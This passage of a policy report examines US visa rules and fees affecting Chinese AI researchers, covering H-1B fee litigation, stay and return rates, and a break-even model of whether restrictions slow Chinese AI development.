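Some of the decline may still be specific to China. India's steep drop pulls down the worldwide figure, so visas for the rest of the world fell by less than 36%, and China's may have fallen more than most other countries'. China's also fell more than the average over the full year. That could reflect Rubio's threat or the closer scrutiny he promised, or it could be because Chinese students apply mostly in summer, when the halt had the most effect.

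Deterrence is plausible, but nobody has measured it directly. A doctorate takes a commitment of five or six years, and by the summer of 2025 Chinese applicants had heard the government threaten students like them in May and welcome them in June. Chen quotes Stephen, a Chinese student planning a US doctorate in computer science, who said the fixed-stay rule left him facing a dilemma. Connolly and Rose report that Harvard's president, Alan Garber, warned that constantly changing policy could put people off. DHS called the fixed-stay rule's effect on student numbers "speculative and difficult to predict". Testing for deterrence would require the number of Chinese applications by month and field, which the State Department's published figures do not give.

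The visa figures don't count AI students separately, so any estimate of how many were lost is rough. Chinese students received about 21,000 fewer visas in the summer of 2025 than in the summer of 2024. If the missing students had the same mix of subjects and levels as those already in the United States, about 4,900 of them would have studied mathematics or computing, roughly 2,900 as graduate students. Some of them may have arrived a term late, and some of the missing visas would have been renewals. Even half of 2,900 would be a large loss compared with the 1,964 people, in all fields, whom consular officers refused under Proclamation 10043 in fiscal 2021.

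## Whom does the $100,000 H-1B fee affect?

Employers paid the fee when they hired people from abroad. It did not apply to most Chinese students already in the United States, because they could switch to an H-1B without leaving. A court ruling stopped collection in the summer of 2026, but DHS has since proposed a second fee of about the same size that would also apply to those students.

### What the payment covered

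Proclamation 10973, which Trump signed on 19 September 2025, restricts the entry of H-1B workers unless their employers pay $100,000 with the petition. Employers had been paying between $2,000 and $5,000, according to *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (Singh, 2026). The proclamation took effect two days after it was signed and was published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). It relies mainly on section 212(f), which Trump also used for Proclamation 10043.

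The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* explains that the order covers only petitions filed after it took effect, and that officials revoked no visas under it. Read literally, the order could also have applied to existing H-1B holders returning from abroad, but the government soon ruled that out.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) published fuller guidance on 20 October 2025. Employers owed the fee for people who were outside the country and had no valid H-1B visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Employers owed nothing for a student who changed status from F-1 to H-1B inside the country. But if she left before USCIS had decided on the change, her employer would have to pay, so a new graduate had a strong reason not to visit her family in China while she waited.

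The Secretary of Homeland Security can exempt a person, a company or an industry if hiring the workers is in the national interest and poses no threat to security or welfare. AI would be an obvious candidate for an industry exemption, but none seems to be public. The October guidance reserved exceptions for very rare cases in which, among other things, no American was available for the job. Employers had to send proof of payment or of an exception with the petition, according to the USCIS notice *Presidential Proclamation on Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). Universities and non-profits had no general exemption.

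### A measure about outsourcing

The proclamation applies to every nationality and mentions neither China nor AI. Trump's main target was IT outsourcing companies, which he accused of replacing American staff with cheaper foreign workers. He noted that IT workers' share of the H-1B programme had risen from 32% in fiscal 2003 to an average of over 65% in the latest five years. He also called abuse of the programme a threat to national security, saying that it involved visa fraud and discouraged Americans from technical careers. He did not mention technology transfer to foreign governments.

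Indians receive most H-1B approvals and Chinese nationals only about an eighth, so any effect of the fee on Chinese AI is incidental. The original fee probably had little effect on the supply of Chinese AI researchers, since most of them enter the US as students and change status later. It affected people whom American companies wanted to hire directly from China, such as a Tsinghua graduate with an offer from a firm in California.

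### Is it a tax?

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, challenged the fee in federal court in Washington. On 23 December 2025 a judge upheld it, finding that Congress had given the president broad power over who enters the US.

Twenty Democratic state attorneys general had more success in Massachusetts, where a judge struck the fee down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The government appealed on 11 June, and the ruling went on hold the next day. On 24 July the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, in Boston, refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The three judges, all appointed by Democratic presidents, thought the government had not shown it was likely to win.

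The legal dispute is over whether the payment is a restriction on entry or a way of raising money. Probably the best argument for the fee is that if the president can bar H-1B workers altogether, he should also be able to admit only those whose employers pay. The counterargument is that the power to exclude people does not include the power to raise money, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

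The First Circuit has refused to stay the Massachusetts decision but has not yet ruled on the appeal. Brown University (2026) incorrectly said that the court had upheld the decision. Singh reports that both this appeal and the Chamber's were still pending on 18 September. Xinhua later counted two federal judges who had blocked the fee, which suggests that the government has also lost a second case.

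Trump extended the proclamation on 18 September 2026, three days before it would have expired. It now runs to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The extension has little practical effect while the Massachusetts ruling stands. But if a higher court lifts that ruling, DHS plans to resume collecting the fee.

Trump justified extending the fee by pointing to a large fall in H-1B registrations from IT outsourcing firms (Kulkarni 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). The fee may well have contributed, but the government also changed the H-1B lottery that spring in a way that hurts employers who pay low wages. The fall in registrations alone is not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

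Alongside the extension, Trump signed an executive order calling for closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreign workers, particularly those accused of laying off Americans while using the H-1B program. The order could affect AI teams at large technology companies. One of the original proclamation's unnamed examples is a software company that was approved for over 5,000 H-1B workers in fiscal 2025 and announced more than 15,000 layoffs around the same time.

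### The proposed second fee

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, a plan published on 25 August 2026, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap of 85,000. The cap includes 20,000 places for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. The fee would apply wherever the worker is (EIG Law, *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*). A Chinese student who finishes a degree in the United States and takes a job at an ordinary company would therefore no longer be exempt, as Brown University warned its recent graduates.

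The new fee would not apply to petitions outside the cap, which include those from universities and from non-profit and government research organisations. Employers would also not pay it to extend a worker's H-1B or to hire someone who already holds one under the cap.

DHS reached the figure by adding up about $8.78 billion in yearly immigration costs across several agencies and dividing by 85,000. About a third of the money would go to USCIS and another third to the immigration courts, which hear deportation cases. The total is larger than USCIS's entire fiscal 2025 funding of $7.4 billion.

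The DHS fee has a different legal basis from the proclamation's payment. Congress lets DHS set fees that recover the full cost of processing immigration applications, including those the government handles for free. DHS concedes that it has never charged one group of applicants for the general costs of other departments. A court might accept such a charge as a fee, but challengers could also use the argument that defeated the proclamation's payment against this one.

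If both charges were in force, an employer hiring from abroad would owe a total of $203,265. These charges would be on top of the OPT fee that DHS proposed in October. If a Chinese graduate used all three years of OPT and then moved to an H-1B, her university would pay $100,000 and her employer would pay $103,265.

DHS expects employers to file 85,000 petitions a year despite the fee, compared with an average of 96,750 over the past five years. DHS relies on a 2026 working paper by the economist George Borjas, who estimated that H-1B workers earn 16.1% less than comparable Americans. At the median H-1B pay of $133,000, an employer would save roughly $150,000 over six years, more than the fee.

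I'd be wrong to apply that average to AI researchers, whose employers often compete for them with very high pay.

Borjas compared workers of similar education, age, occupation and location, but a company that pays its Chinese and American researchers the same has no wage savings to offset the fee. A worker can also leave long before six years are up, and her next employer would not have to pay the fee.

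DHS also argues from its own data that demand for H-1B workers responds little to fees. Those data cover fiscal 2021 to 2025, when a typical new charge was the $600 asylum fee of 2024, so they are a poor guide to how employers would respond to a charge of $103,265. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Institute for Progress expects demand to fall sharply and thinks employers might not fill the cap.

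The public could comment on the proposal until 24 September 2026. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December, and no later ruling seems to have reinstated the proclamation's payment, so employers probably owe neither charge now. A final rule before April 2027 would affect next season's hires.

### A lottery weighted by pay

Employers submitted 343,981 H-1B registrations for the fiscal 2026 cap, about four for every place. USCIS used to choose among the candidates at random, but since 27 February 2026 it has given better odds to those with higher pay, a change Trump had asked for in the proclamation.

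The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation and area. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, a candidate at the top level gets four entries in the H-1B lottery, and a candidate at the lowest level gets one. The level depends on the salary offered, so a new graduate can get four entries if an AI company offers a high enough salary.

This should help large AI developers keep Chinese researchers. The proposed fee might help them further by driving away employers who cannot afford it. A developer that can afford it would then face less competition for places, and might prefer paying $103,265 to losing a researcher in the lottery.

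### Three hires

The cost to an employer depends on where the researcher is, what kind of organisation is hiring and which charge applies. In the hypothetical examples used here, a large AI developer pays a new researcher $400,000 a year, excluding equity and bonuses, and a small AI safety non-profit pays $133,000, the H-1B median. Percentages are shares of first-year pay.

| Hire | Original payment | Proposed fee |
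| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese doctoral graduate in California, large developer | None | $103,265 (26%) |
| Chinese researcher in Beijing, large developer | $100,000 (25%) | $103,265 (26%) |
| Same researcher, safety non-profit under the cap | $100,000 (75%) | $103,265 (78%) |
| Same researcher, safety non-profit exempt from the cap | $100,000 (75%) | None |

Under the original order, the developer does not owe the fee for the California graduate, provided she stays in the country while USCIS considers her change of status. Under the proposed rule, the fee would come to about 4% of her pay over six years, and a company that badly wants her would probably pay it. Her American doctorate also makes her eligible for the additional 20,000 places in the lottery, and she can work on OPT while she waits, perhaps through several lotteries.

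The researcher in Beijing has neither advantage. Either charge alone would cost the developer about the same for him, but both together would cost $203,265, or 51% of his first year's pay. The developer could avoid both by employing him in an office outside the United States, or by seeking an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no annual cap.

The original payment is much harder for the non-profit to afford. If its yearly income is $2 million, $100,000 is 5% of that. The proposed rule would not remove this cost, so if a higher court revived the original payment, the non-profit would owe it for anyone hired from abroad. But a non-profit research organisation is exempt from the cap, and so from the proposed fee and the lottery. Being a non-profit is not enough by itself to qualify for this exemption, and a group that mainly trains people or campaigns for laws might not.

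DHS treats a cost above 1% of revenue as significant for a small employer. The proposed fee would exceed that threshold for any organisation with revenue below about $10.3 million. DHS estimates that this includes 11,051 of the 14,541 small employers that filed petitions under the cap in fiscal 2025. It decided against exempting small employers because it feared that other employers would exploit the exemption.

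The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the fee would not apply to a change of employer, so a non-profit that did not qualify could still hire a Chinese researcher who already held an H-1B under the cap. It could recruit the California graduate after the large developer had paid for her, if she would accept the lower salary. It could not hire the researcher in Beijing unless it could raise the money.

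## Are fewer Chinese researchers coming to the United States, and are more going home?

Fewer Chinese researchers are probably coming to the United States and more are probably going home, but most Chinese scientists who finish an American doctorate still stay. Both changes began before Proclamation 10043, and no study seems to have measured how much the visa rules contributed to them.

### Fewer new doctoral students

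The most careful evidence on arrivals comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. It uses standardized CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their education and jobs, and covers 129,223 people who started a STEM doctorate somewhere in the world between 2008 and 2019. An algorithm classed 16% of them as ethnically Chinese from their names.

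Flynn and colleagues estimate that after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen, the share of ethnically Chinese students choosing a US doctorate fell by 3.5 percentage points more than the share among other students. The estimate adjusts for year, field and the country of the student's previous degree. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in the two groups, because American doctorates might have lost appeal for everyone, in which case a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. In a hypothetical example, if the share fell from 30% to 26% among ethnically Chinese students and from 22% to 21.5% among everyone else, the estimated effect would be 4 points minus 0.5, or 3.5 points.

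The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tensions. Their trends were the same before 2016, which makes the assumption more credible.

People quote this result as a fall of either 3.5 percentage points or 15%. Both describe the same decline, because about 23% of everyone in the sample chose a US doctorate, and 3.5 points is 15% of that average. A line in NBER's summary of the paper, *US-China, STEM Researchers, and Students* (2024), puts the decline at "almost 4 percent", but the text below it uses the correct unit, giving 3.7 percentage points.

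The fall was larger (5.8 points) among students from the highest-ranked universities. Students who already had an American degree were barely affected. Most of those who stayed away from the United States went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues found no rise in the share who enrolled in China, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese universities had simply become more attractive. Ethnically Chinese students with a previous degree from outside China also became 2.3 points less likely to choose the United States, which suggests that hostility towards Chinese people contributed to the fall.

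The study stops in 2019, the year before Trump signed Proclamation 10043, so it cannot measure that rule's effect. It shows that a large decline can happen without a formal ban. The researchers estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students missed out on US doctorates over the four years, or 1,440 a year. CSET later estimated that the proclamation would affect far fewer, about 820 new doctoral students a year. Both numbers are rough, and people who post CVs on ORCID publish more than the average academic.

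No study of the years since 2019 is as careful. The *Financial Times* reportedly found in April 2026 that the share of Tsinghua engineers applying for US doctorates had fallen from about 50% to 20%. If the figure is right, the drop is important because Tsinghua matters more to Chinese AI than any other university, but it could reflect better options at home as much as fear of a visa refusal. Stanford researchers found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covers all nationalities, and more scholars were still arriving than leaving.

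### The 30-to-1 ratio

The main source on AI researchers in particular is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo began in 2020. It samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS and uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ran the third round, published as *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September 2026. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the figures for the first round.

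| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those authors based in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Share of authors at US institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% | 42% |

Most of the rise in the second row comes from the growth of research inside China, so it does not show that Chinese researchers have stopped going to the United States. The figure would rise even if nobody changed their plans, as long as people already in China got more papers accepted. Combining the published shares suggests that Chinese-origin authors at US institutions made up about 16% of all NeurIPS authors in 2019, 16–17% in 2022 and 14% in 2025. The conference grew a great deal over those years, so the number of these authors probably rose.

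The Carnegie Endowment attributes the shift to a booming Chinese job market and tighter US visa restrictions, such as Proclamation 10043. Both explanations are plausible, but the study does not test either. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that many of the authors chose where to study or work several years ago, so the effects of recent visa rules and funding cuts may not show yet.

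The press has widely misread the same study's ratio of 30 to 1. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one in China who had made "the opposite journey". IANS, an Indian news agency, took this to mean that one researcher had moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States.

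Carnegie's count was narrower. It compared authors with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States to authors with an American first degree who work in China. Yang Zhilin, who went from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon and back to Beijing, would be in neither group. A Chinese citizen who took a bachelor's degree in California and then joined a laboratory in Shanghai would count as an American who had gone to China. The ratio therefore cannot show how many Chinese researchers go home. It also reflects where people were working in 2025, regardless of when they moved. The ratio in 2022 was 46 to 1.

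### Most of those who graduate still stay

The US government tracks the stay rate, the share of foreign graduates still in the country a set number of years after graduating. NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science, counted 15,800 people from China on temporary visas who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019. In 2023, 13,150 of them, or 83%, still lived in the United States. The rate for Indians was 86%, and NCSES put the average for all countries at 73%.

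The Chinese stay rate used to be higher. More than nine in ten of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The timing of the fall does not fit well with the politics of the past decade. Flynn and colleagues cite an official rate of 83% for Chinese students who graduated in 2012, the same as the latest figure. Part of the earlier fall may also reflect a change in the source data. A note to NCSES's *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* warns that, because of this change, estimates from before 2011 may not be comparable with later ones.

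Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on AI researchers from the first round of the Talent Tracker. Its sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 people of Chinese origin who were then at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. If the 100 were a random sample of such researchers, the true share who stayed would probably be between 79% and 92%.

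That is strong evidence against a mass departure of established researchers, but it provides very little evidence about newcomers. Everyone in the sample had already got a visa, reached an American institution and published at a leading conference before the proclamation. Some probably had green cards by the time visa policy tightened again in 2025. A student who finished at Tsinghua in 2021 and never applied to an American university could not be in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang make much the same point, and they worry more about the supply of new arrivals than about departures.

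A doctoral student at the University of Texas gave KrASIA a less reassuring estimate, that about 30% of the AI researchers around him return to China. This is one person's impression, but it concerns people now finishing their degrees, who are not in the 2019 group. The Chinese companies Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees.

Flynn and colleagues also found some weakening among 50,890 people who took jobs soon after graduating from US institutions. The share of ethnically Chinese graduates who took a first job in the United States fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to other graduates. Since about 90% of graduates took a first job there, this is a proportional fall of only 4%. The fall was 5.9 points for those whose previous degree came from China. The official stay rate shows no such drop, perhaps because it covers a broader group, or because some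 graduates leave for a first job and come back later.

The same study found that tensions affected scientists who never moved. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 2% to 6% less after 2016 than similar colleagues, depending on the measure, and became 7% more likely to stop publishing. The study's rough estimate is that 1,286 people stopped who would otherwise have continued.

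Less knowledge also flowed from the United States to China, as measured by citations. Chinese teams cited American papers less relative to British ones, by about 6.5% for all papers and 10% for those published in the previous five years. American teams cited Chinese work about as much as before.

Yet scientists in China do not seem to have suffered much. Those who had relied mainly on American research published about as much after 2016 as those who had relied mainly on British research. In engineering and computing combined, the first group may have published about 6% less, but the estimate is uncertain. The sample was too small to examine AI separately.

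### More returnees, from a small base

Every count of returning scientists shows a rise. A 2026 study, summarised by the Stanford Center, tracked authors in highly selective journals. It counted someone as a returnee if they had an ethnically Chinese name and their affiliation moved from abroad to China. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees over the whole period came from the United States. The journals cover chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so the study provides little evidence about AI.

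*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traced affiliations across more than 2.3 million papers to count the Chinese-origin scientists returning from the US each year. It grouped computer science with engineering. By 2018, the number returning was four to five times the 2005–2010 annual average for junior researchers and three to four times for experienced ones. It then rose faster, reaching five to six times the average by 2021 outside the life sciences.

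In *Coming Home*, a blog post for the Institute for China-America Studies, Kim quotes head counts from the later published version of that research. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 left in 2021, and the share of them who went to China grew from 48% to 67%. These figures imply that the number moving to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760.

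These numbers are small beside the number who stay. Of the people from China who graduated in the three years 2017–19, about 2,700 had left by 2023 and 13,150 remained. The number of returnees can also rise partly because there are more Chinese scientists abroad. Xie and colleagues describe the number who have returned as very small relative to the whole group.

They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though not necessarily for China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

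Anyone eligible could answer the survey, and frightened people had more reason to do so. Xie and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the fear. Many more people also think about leaving than actually leave, as the stay rates show. The same applies to the 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students, in which about half planned to go home. Kim contrasts that result with an earlier stay figure of 87% and calls the difference a "striking reversal", but it may show only that people's plans change.

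Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who left senior American posts for jobs in China that year. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first plant-identification app.

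Several of the best-documented cases involve chip engineers rather than AI researchers. Wang Huanyu, for example, left Apple's chip team in California in December 2024 for a university post in Wuhan. Kim reports that at least 85 scientists and engineers moved from American jobs to Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. These moves may be the start of a larger trend, but nobody compiles a matching list of those who stayed, so lists of people who left can't be used to calculate the rate of departure.

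A low return rate can still matter if the people who go home are unusually able. Of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found, two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities.

### How much of this is visa policy?

Visa rules probably affect arrivals more than returns. A visa refusal keeps a new student out, whereas a professor with a green card does not need an F-1 or J-1 visa to stay. Returns also began growing more than a decade before the proclamation.

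A more obvious possible cause of the faster rise after 2018 is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that often investigated academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. According to Xie and colleagues, it openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. One of those prosecuted was Gang Chen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. In the survey, 67% of those who felt unsafe cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

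The fall in arrivals began two years before the China Initiative, so the Initiative cannot explain all of it. Visa policy may explain some of the fall even before 2020. Flynn and colleagues note that the FBI barred some Chinese scholars from the country in these years. Sheehan and Zhuang report long delays in visa renewals from 2018, and talk in Washington of banning Chinese students altogether.

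Covid is the hardest factor to separate from the proclamation, because the two came within four months of each other. In February 2020 the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and in March China closed its borders to most visitors. In late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic. A fall in Chinese arrivals after 2020 is therefore weak evidence of the proclamation's effect unless a study removes the effect of the pandemic.

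Research funding has become a problem separate from visas since Trump returned to office. BusinessWorld's *Trump visa cuts and tariff hikes turn more Chinese students away* describes Yao, a 25-year-old biology student in Chicago whose university deferred her doctoral place because of funding cuts. If she ends up studying elsewhere, US statistics will include one fewer Chinese doctoral student, mainly for a reason other than visa policy.

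Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley pay packages are frequently double or triple those at China's big technology firms, though the gap is narrowing. Many returnees are therefore giving up higher pay. Lee points to the chance to do leading research in China, and to the "bamboo ceiling" that many Chinese people meet in American workplaces. Kim reports that 41% of the graduate students who planned to return gave reuniting with family as their main reason. The eldest members of China's one-child generation are now in their forties, and many have ageing parents and no siblings to help care for them.

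The Chinese government also restricts foreign travel by some AI workers. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

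These limits apply to established staff rather than students, so they cannot explain a fall in doctoral applications. They could reduce visits and mid-career moves to the United States. In data that record only where people work, that reduction would look like an effect of US policy. The limits might also make some Chinese researchers in California hesitate to return to China, since they could now lose the freedom to travel if they took a senior job in Beijing.

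American visa rules may keep some Chinese researchers in the United States. In The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), Chinese researchers said they were wary of leaving the country in case officials refused to let them back in. They may skip a conference in Shanghai or a visit to a prospective employer. Over several years, the same worry could also persuade some of them to leave for good.

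No published study seems to isolate the effect of Proclamation 10043. It led to 1,964 visa refusals in fiscal 2021, but that count doesn't show where the applicants went or how many would have enrolled and stayed.

A better test would compare graduates of the eleven universities that the proclamation is thought to cover with graduates of similar universities that it does not. Covid, American funding cuts and Chinese salaries should affect both groups about equally, so a gap that opened after June 2020 would be evidence that the proclamation had an effect. Because the State Department has never published its list, some students at the second group of universities may also have given up on going to the United States, and the comparison would then understate the effect. Researchers could start with the graduate-destination reports that CSET used for 2019, if the universities still publish them.

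## Do visa restrictions slow Chinese AI development?

Visa restrictions probably don't slow Chinese AI development by much. Rules that turn away doctoral students may even speed it up a little, because most of those students would have stayed in the United States. Rules aimed at people who would have returned to China anyway are more likely to slow it. Fees on work after graduation are the least likely to, because graduates who return home because of the fees take their American training with them.

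### A break-even model

A simple model illustrates when China loses more from a visa restriction, through missed training, than it gains by keeping more researchers. Its inputs are uncertain. If the United States admits N Chinese students, a share *s* stays and the rest return to China with their productivity raised by *u*, so *u* = 1 means that American training doubles a researcher's productivity. If the United States refuses them all, a share *d* settles in third countries and the rest work in China without the extra training.

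With open doors, China gets N(1 − *s*) researchers, each worth 1 + *u*. With the restriction, it gets N(1 − *d*) researchers, each worth 1. N cancels out, so the restriction lowers China's research strength only if

(1 − *s*)(1 + *u*) > 1 − *d*

or, rearranged, if *u* is greater than (*s* − *d*)/(1 − *s*).

If nobody settles elsewhere (*d* = 0) and the stay rate is 83%, the official figure for Chinese doctoral graduates, *u* would have to exceed about 4.9 for visa restrictions to slow Chinese AI development. Only 17 of every 100 refused students would have returned to China, so each would have to be worth almost six home-trained researchers to make up for the 83 who would have stayed in the US. At a stay rate of 50%, *u* would only have to exceed 1.

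Researchers dispute the value of *s*. In *Brain Freeze* (2025), Clemens, Neufeld and Nice compared the number of foreign STEM graduates living in the United States in 2023 with the number who graduated in each earlier year. They estimate that 60–65% of those with doctorates, and 38% of STEM graduates at all levels, were still there after eight years. They suspect that the surveys behind some higher estimates miss people who have left. Their figures cover all nationalities, though, and Chinese doctoral graduates stay more often than average.

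This table shows the value that *u* must exceed for a restriction to weaken China:

| Share who would have stayed (*s*) | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.1 | always weakens China |

About three-quarters of the people Proclamation 10043 affects are prospective master's students, so a stay rate closer to 38% may be more accurate for them. That rate makes the threshold much lower, but a year or two of master's coursework probably adds much less than a doctorate.

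A high *d* makes restriction look effective because the model counts anyone who settles in Canada as lost to China. Flynn and colleagues found that most of the students who turned away from American doctorates after 2016 went to other English-speaking countries. But students who go to Britain may not settle there, and Chinese scientists have tended to go home from Europe more often than from the United States. Suppose all 100 refused students get equally good training in Britain and 40 of them go home. China then has 40 trained researchers instead of 17, so the restriction has helped it however large *u* is.

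Refusing a doctoral student a visa also helps China at first if she stays there. A Chinese laboratory has her work from the first year, and any loss to China comes only after she would have returned from the United States.

The break-even condition applies to rules that stop students before they begin their training. The proposed fees on OPT and the H-1B affect people who have already been trained. If the fees push ten graduates to go home, China gains 10(1 + *u*) researchers' worth of work, so the more valuable the training, the more the fees help China. The exception is when a student never enrols because she expects no American job afterwards, in which case the fee works like a visa refusal.

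### How much does American training add?

Nobody seems to have measured *u* for AI researchers. The closest evidence concerns scientists China recruited from abroad. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) studied the Young Thousand Talents programme. Between 2011 and 2017, the programme selected 3,589 scientists, generally under 40, for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions. Recruits received about $75,000 each and could apply for research money. About 60% had done postdoctoral work in the United States.

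The average recruit had published 21.6 papers in the previous five years, compared with 10.5 for scholars in the departments they joined. (Elsewhere the same paper gives the recruits' figure as 36.) Foreign training can explain only part of this difference, because the programme accepted fewer than a quarter of applicants and presumably chose the best. If it explained the whole difference, *u* would be about 1, or 2.4 using the higher figure. Paper counts also miss differences in quality.

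Ash and colleagues compared the earliest recruits with similar researchers of Chinese descent who had also worked abroad but had not joined the programme. The recruits published less for about three years after moving, then 13.5% more in the next three, so the overall effect was about zero. The comparison cannot measure *u*, because both groups had foreign experience, but it does suggest that scientists keep their skills when they move to China, as the model assumes.

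The recruits' new colleagues each published about 0.1 more papers a year than comparable scholars elsewhere, with no gain in citations. The extra papers appeared mainly in mid-ranked journals. Because the departments were large, with some 255,000 scholars across 751 departments, the effect adds up to about seven extra papers a year for each recruit, counting a joint paper once for each colleague who wrote it. That is two to three and a half times what a typical colleague published.

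The restriction weakens China when *u* + *k* exceeds the threshold in the table, where *k* is this help to colleagues in the same units as *u*. On the most generous reading of the paper counts, *u* + *k* could reach 4.9 for these hand-picked recruits. Measured by citations, *k* is about zero and the sum falls well short. An ordinary doctoral student would probably add less than these recruits on either measure.

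Almost all of the gain to colleagues came from recruits with doctorates from outside China, who made up about 60% of recruits. That fits the idea that they brought knowledge their departments lacked. Tian (2025), in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, seems to contradict this, concluding that returnees with Chinese rather than foreign degrees have driven the growth of China's research output. Both findings can be right, because Ash et al. measured the effect on colleagues and Tian measured research output. Tian also found that the gap in output between Chinese scientists at home and abroad had narrowed substantially, so *u* is probably smaller than it used to be.

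The study of elite journals summarised by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions suggests a larger *k*. It followed scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors and then wrote their first paper with a returnee. The quality of their work, judged by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three years. If *u* is 1 and the stay rate is 83%, a returnee would need about 26 such collaborators to reach the threshold. A professor with a large laboratory might have that many over a career, but most returnees would not.

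The same study linked one more returnee at a typical institution to a 17% gain in quality among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. If returnees caused that gain, it would easily be large enough to decide the net effect, since 100 colleagues improving by 17% add as much as 17 more researchers. But a university that is improving for other reasons also attracts returnees. The researchers adjusted for each institution's existing strength, but that may not rule out this explanation.

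Neither study provides much evidence about AI. Computer science made up about 5% of the Young Thousand Talents recruits' publications, and the elite-journal study excluded the field. Returnees' performance also varied by field. Chemists who went home did better than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, while life scientists did worse.

### Who built DeepSeek?

The best evidence on AI covers a single company, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models rivalled American ones in early 2025. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 356 researchers behind seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

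These figures contradict Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking*, which describes the DeepSeek team as "entirely educated in China". The exact home-trained share is uncertain because 85 authors had no known affiliation. It would be 65% if all of them had worked only in China and 41% if none had. A student who took an American master's degree without publishing might also be counted as home-trained.

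Even the lowest figure shows that a Chinese company can build strong models with a large staff trained in China. Visa restrictions may still have made a difference. Some of the 145 may have wanted an American doctorate but been refused a visa or deterred from applying, in which case the restrictions helped supply DeepSeek with staff.

The 80 researchers with American ties were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. That average can't be used to estimate *u*, because able students are more likely to win places at American universities, and older researchers have had more time both to go abroad and to collect citations. Comparing it with the median of 681 for all the authors would also be misleading, since a few highly cited papers can raise an average far above the median.

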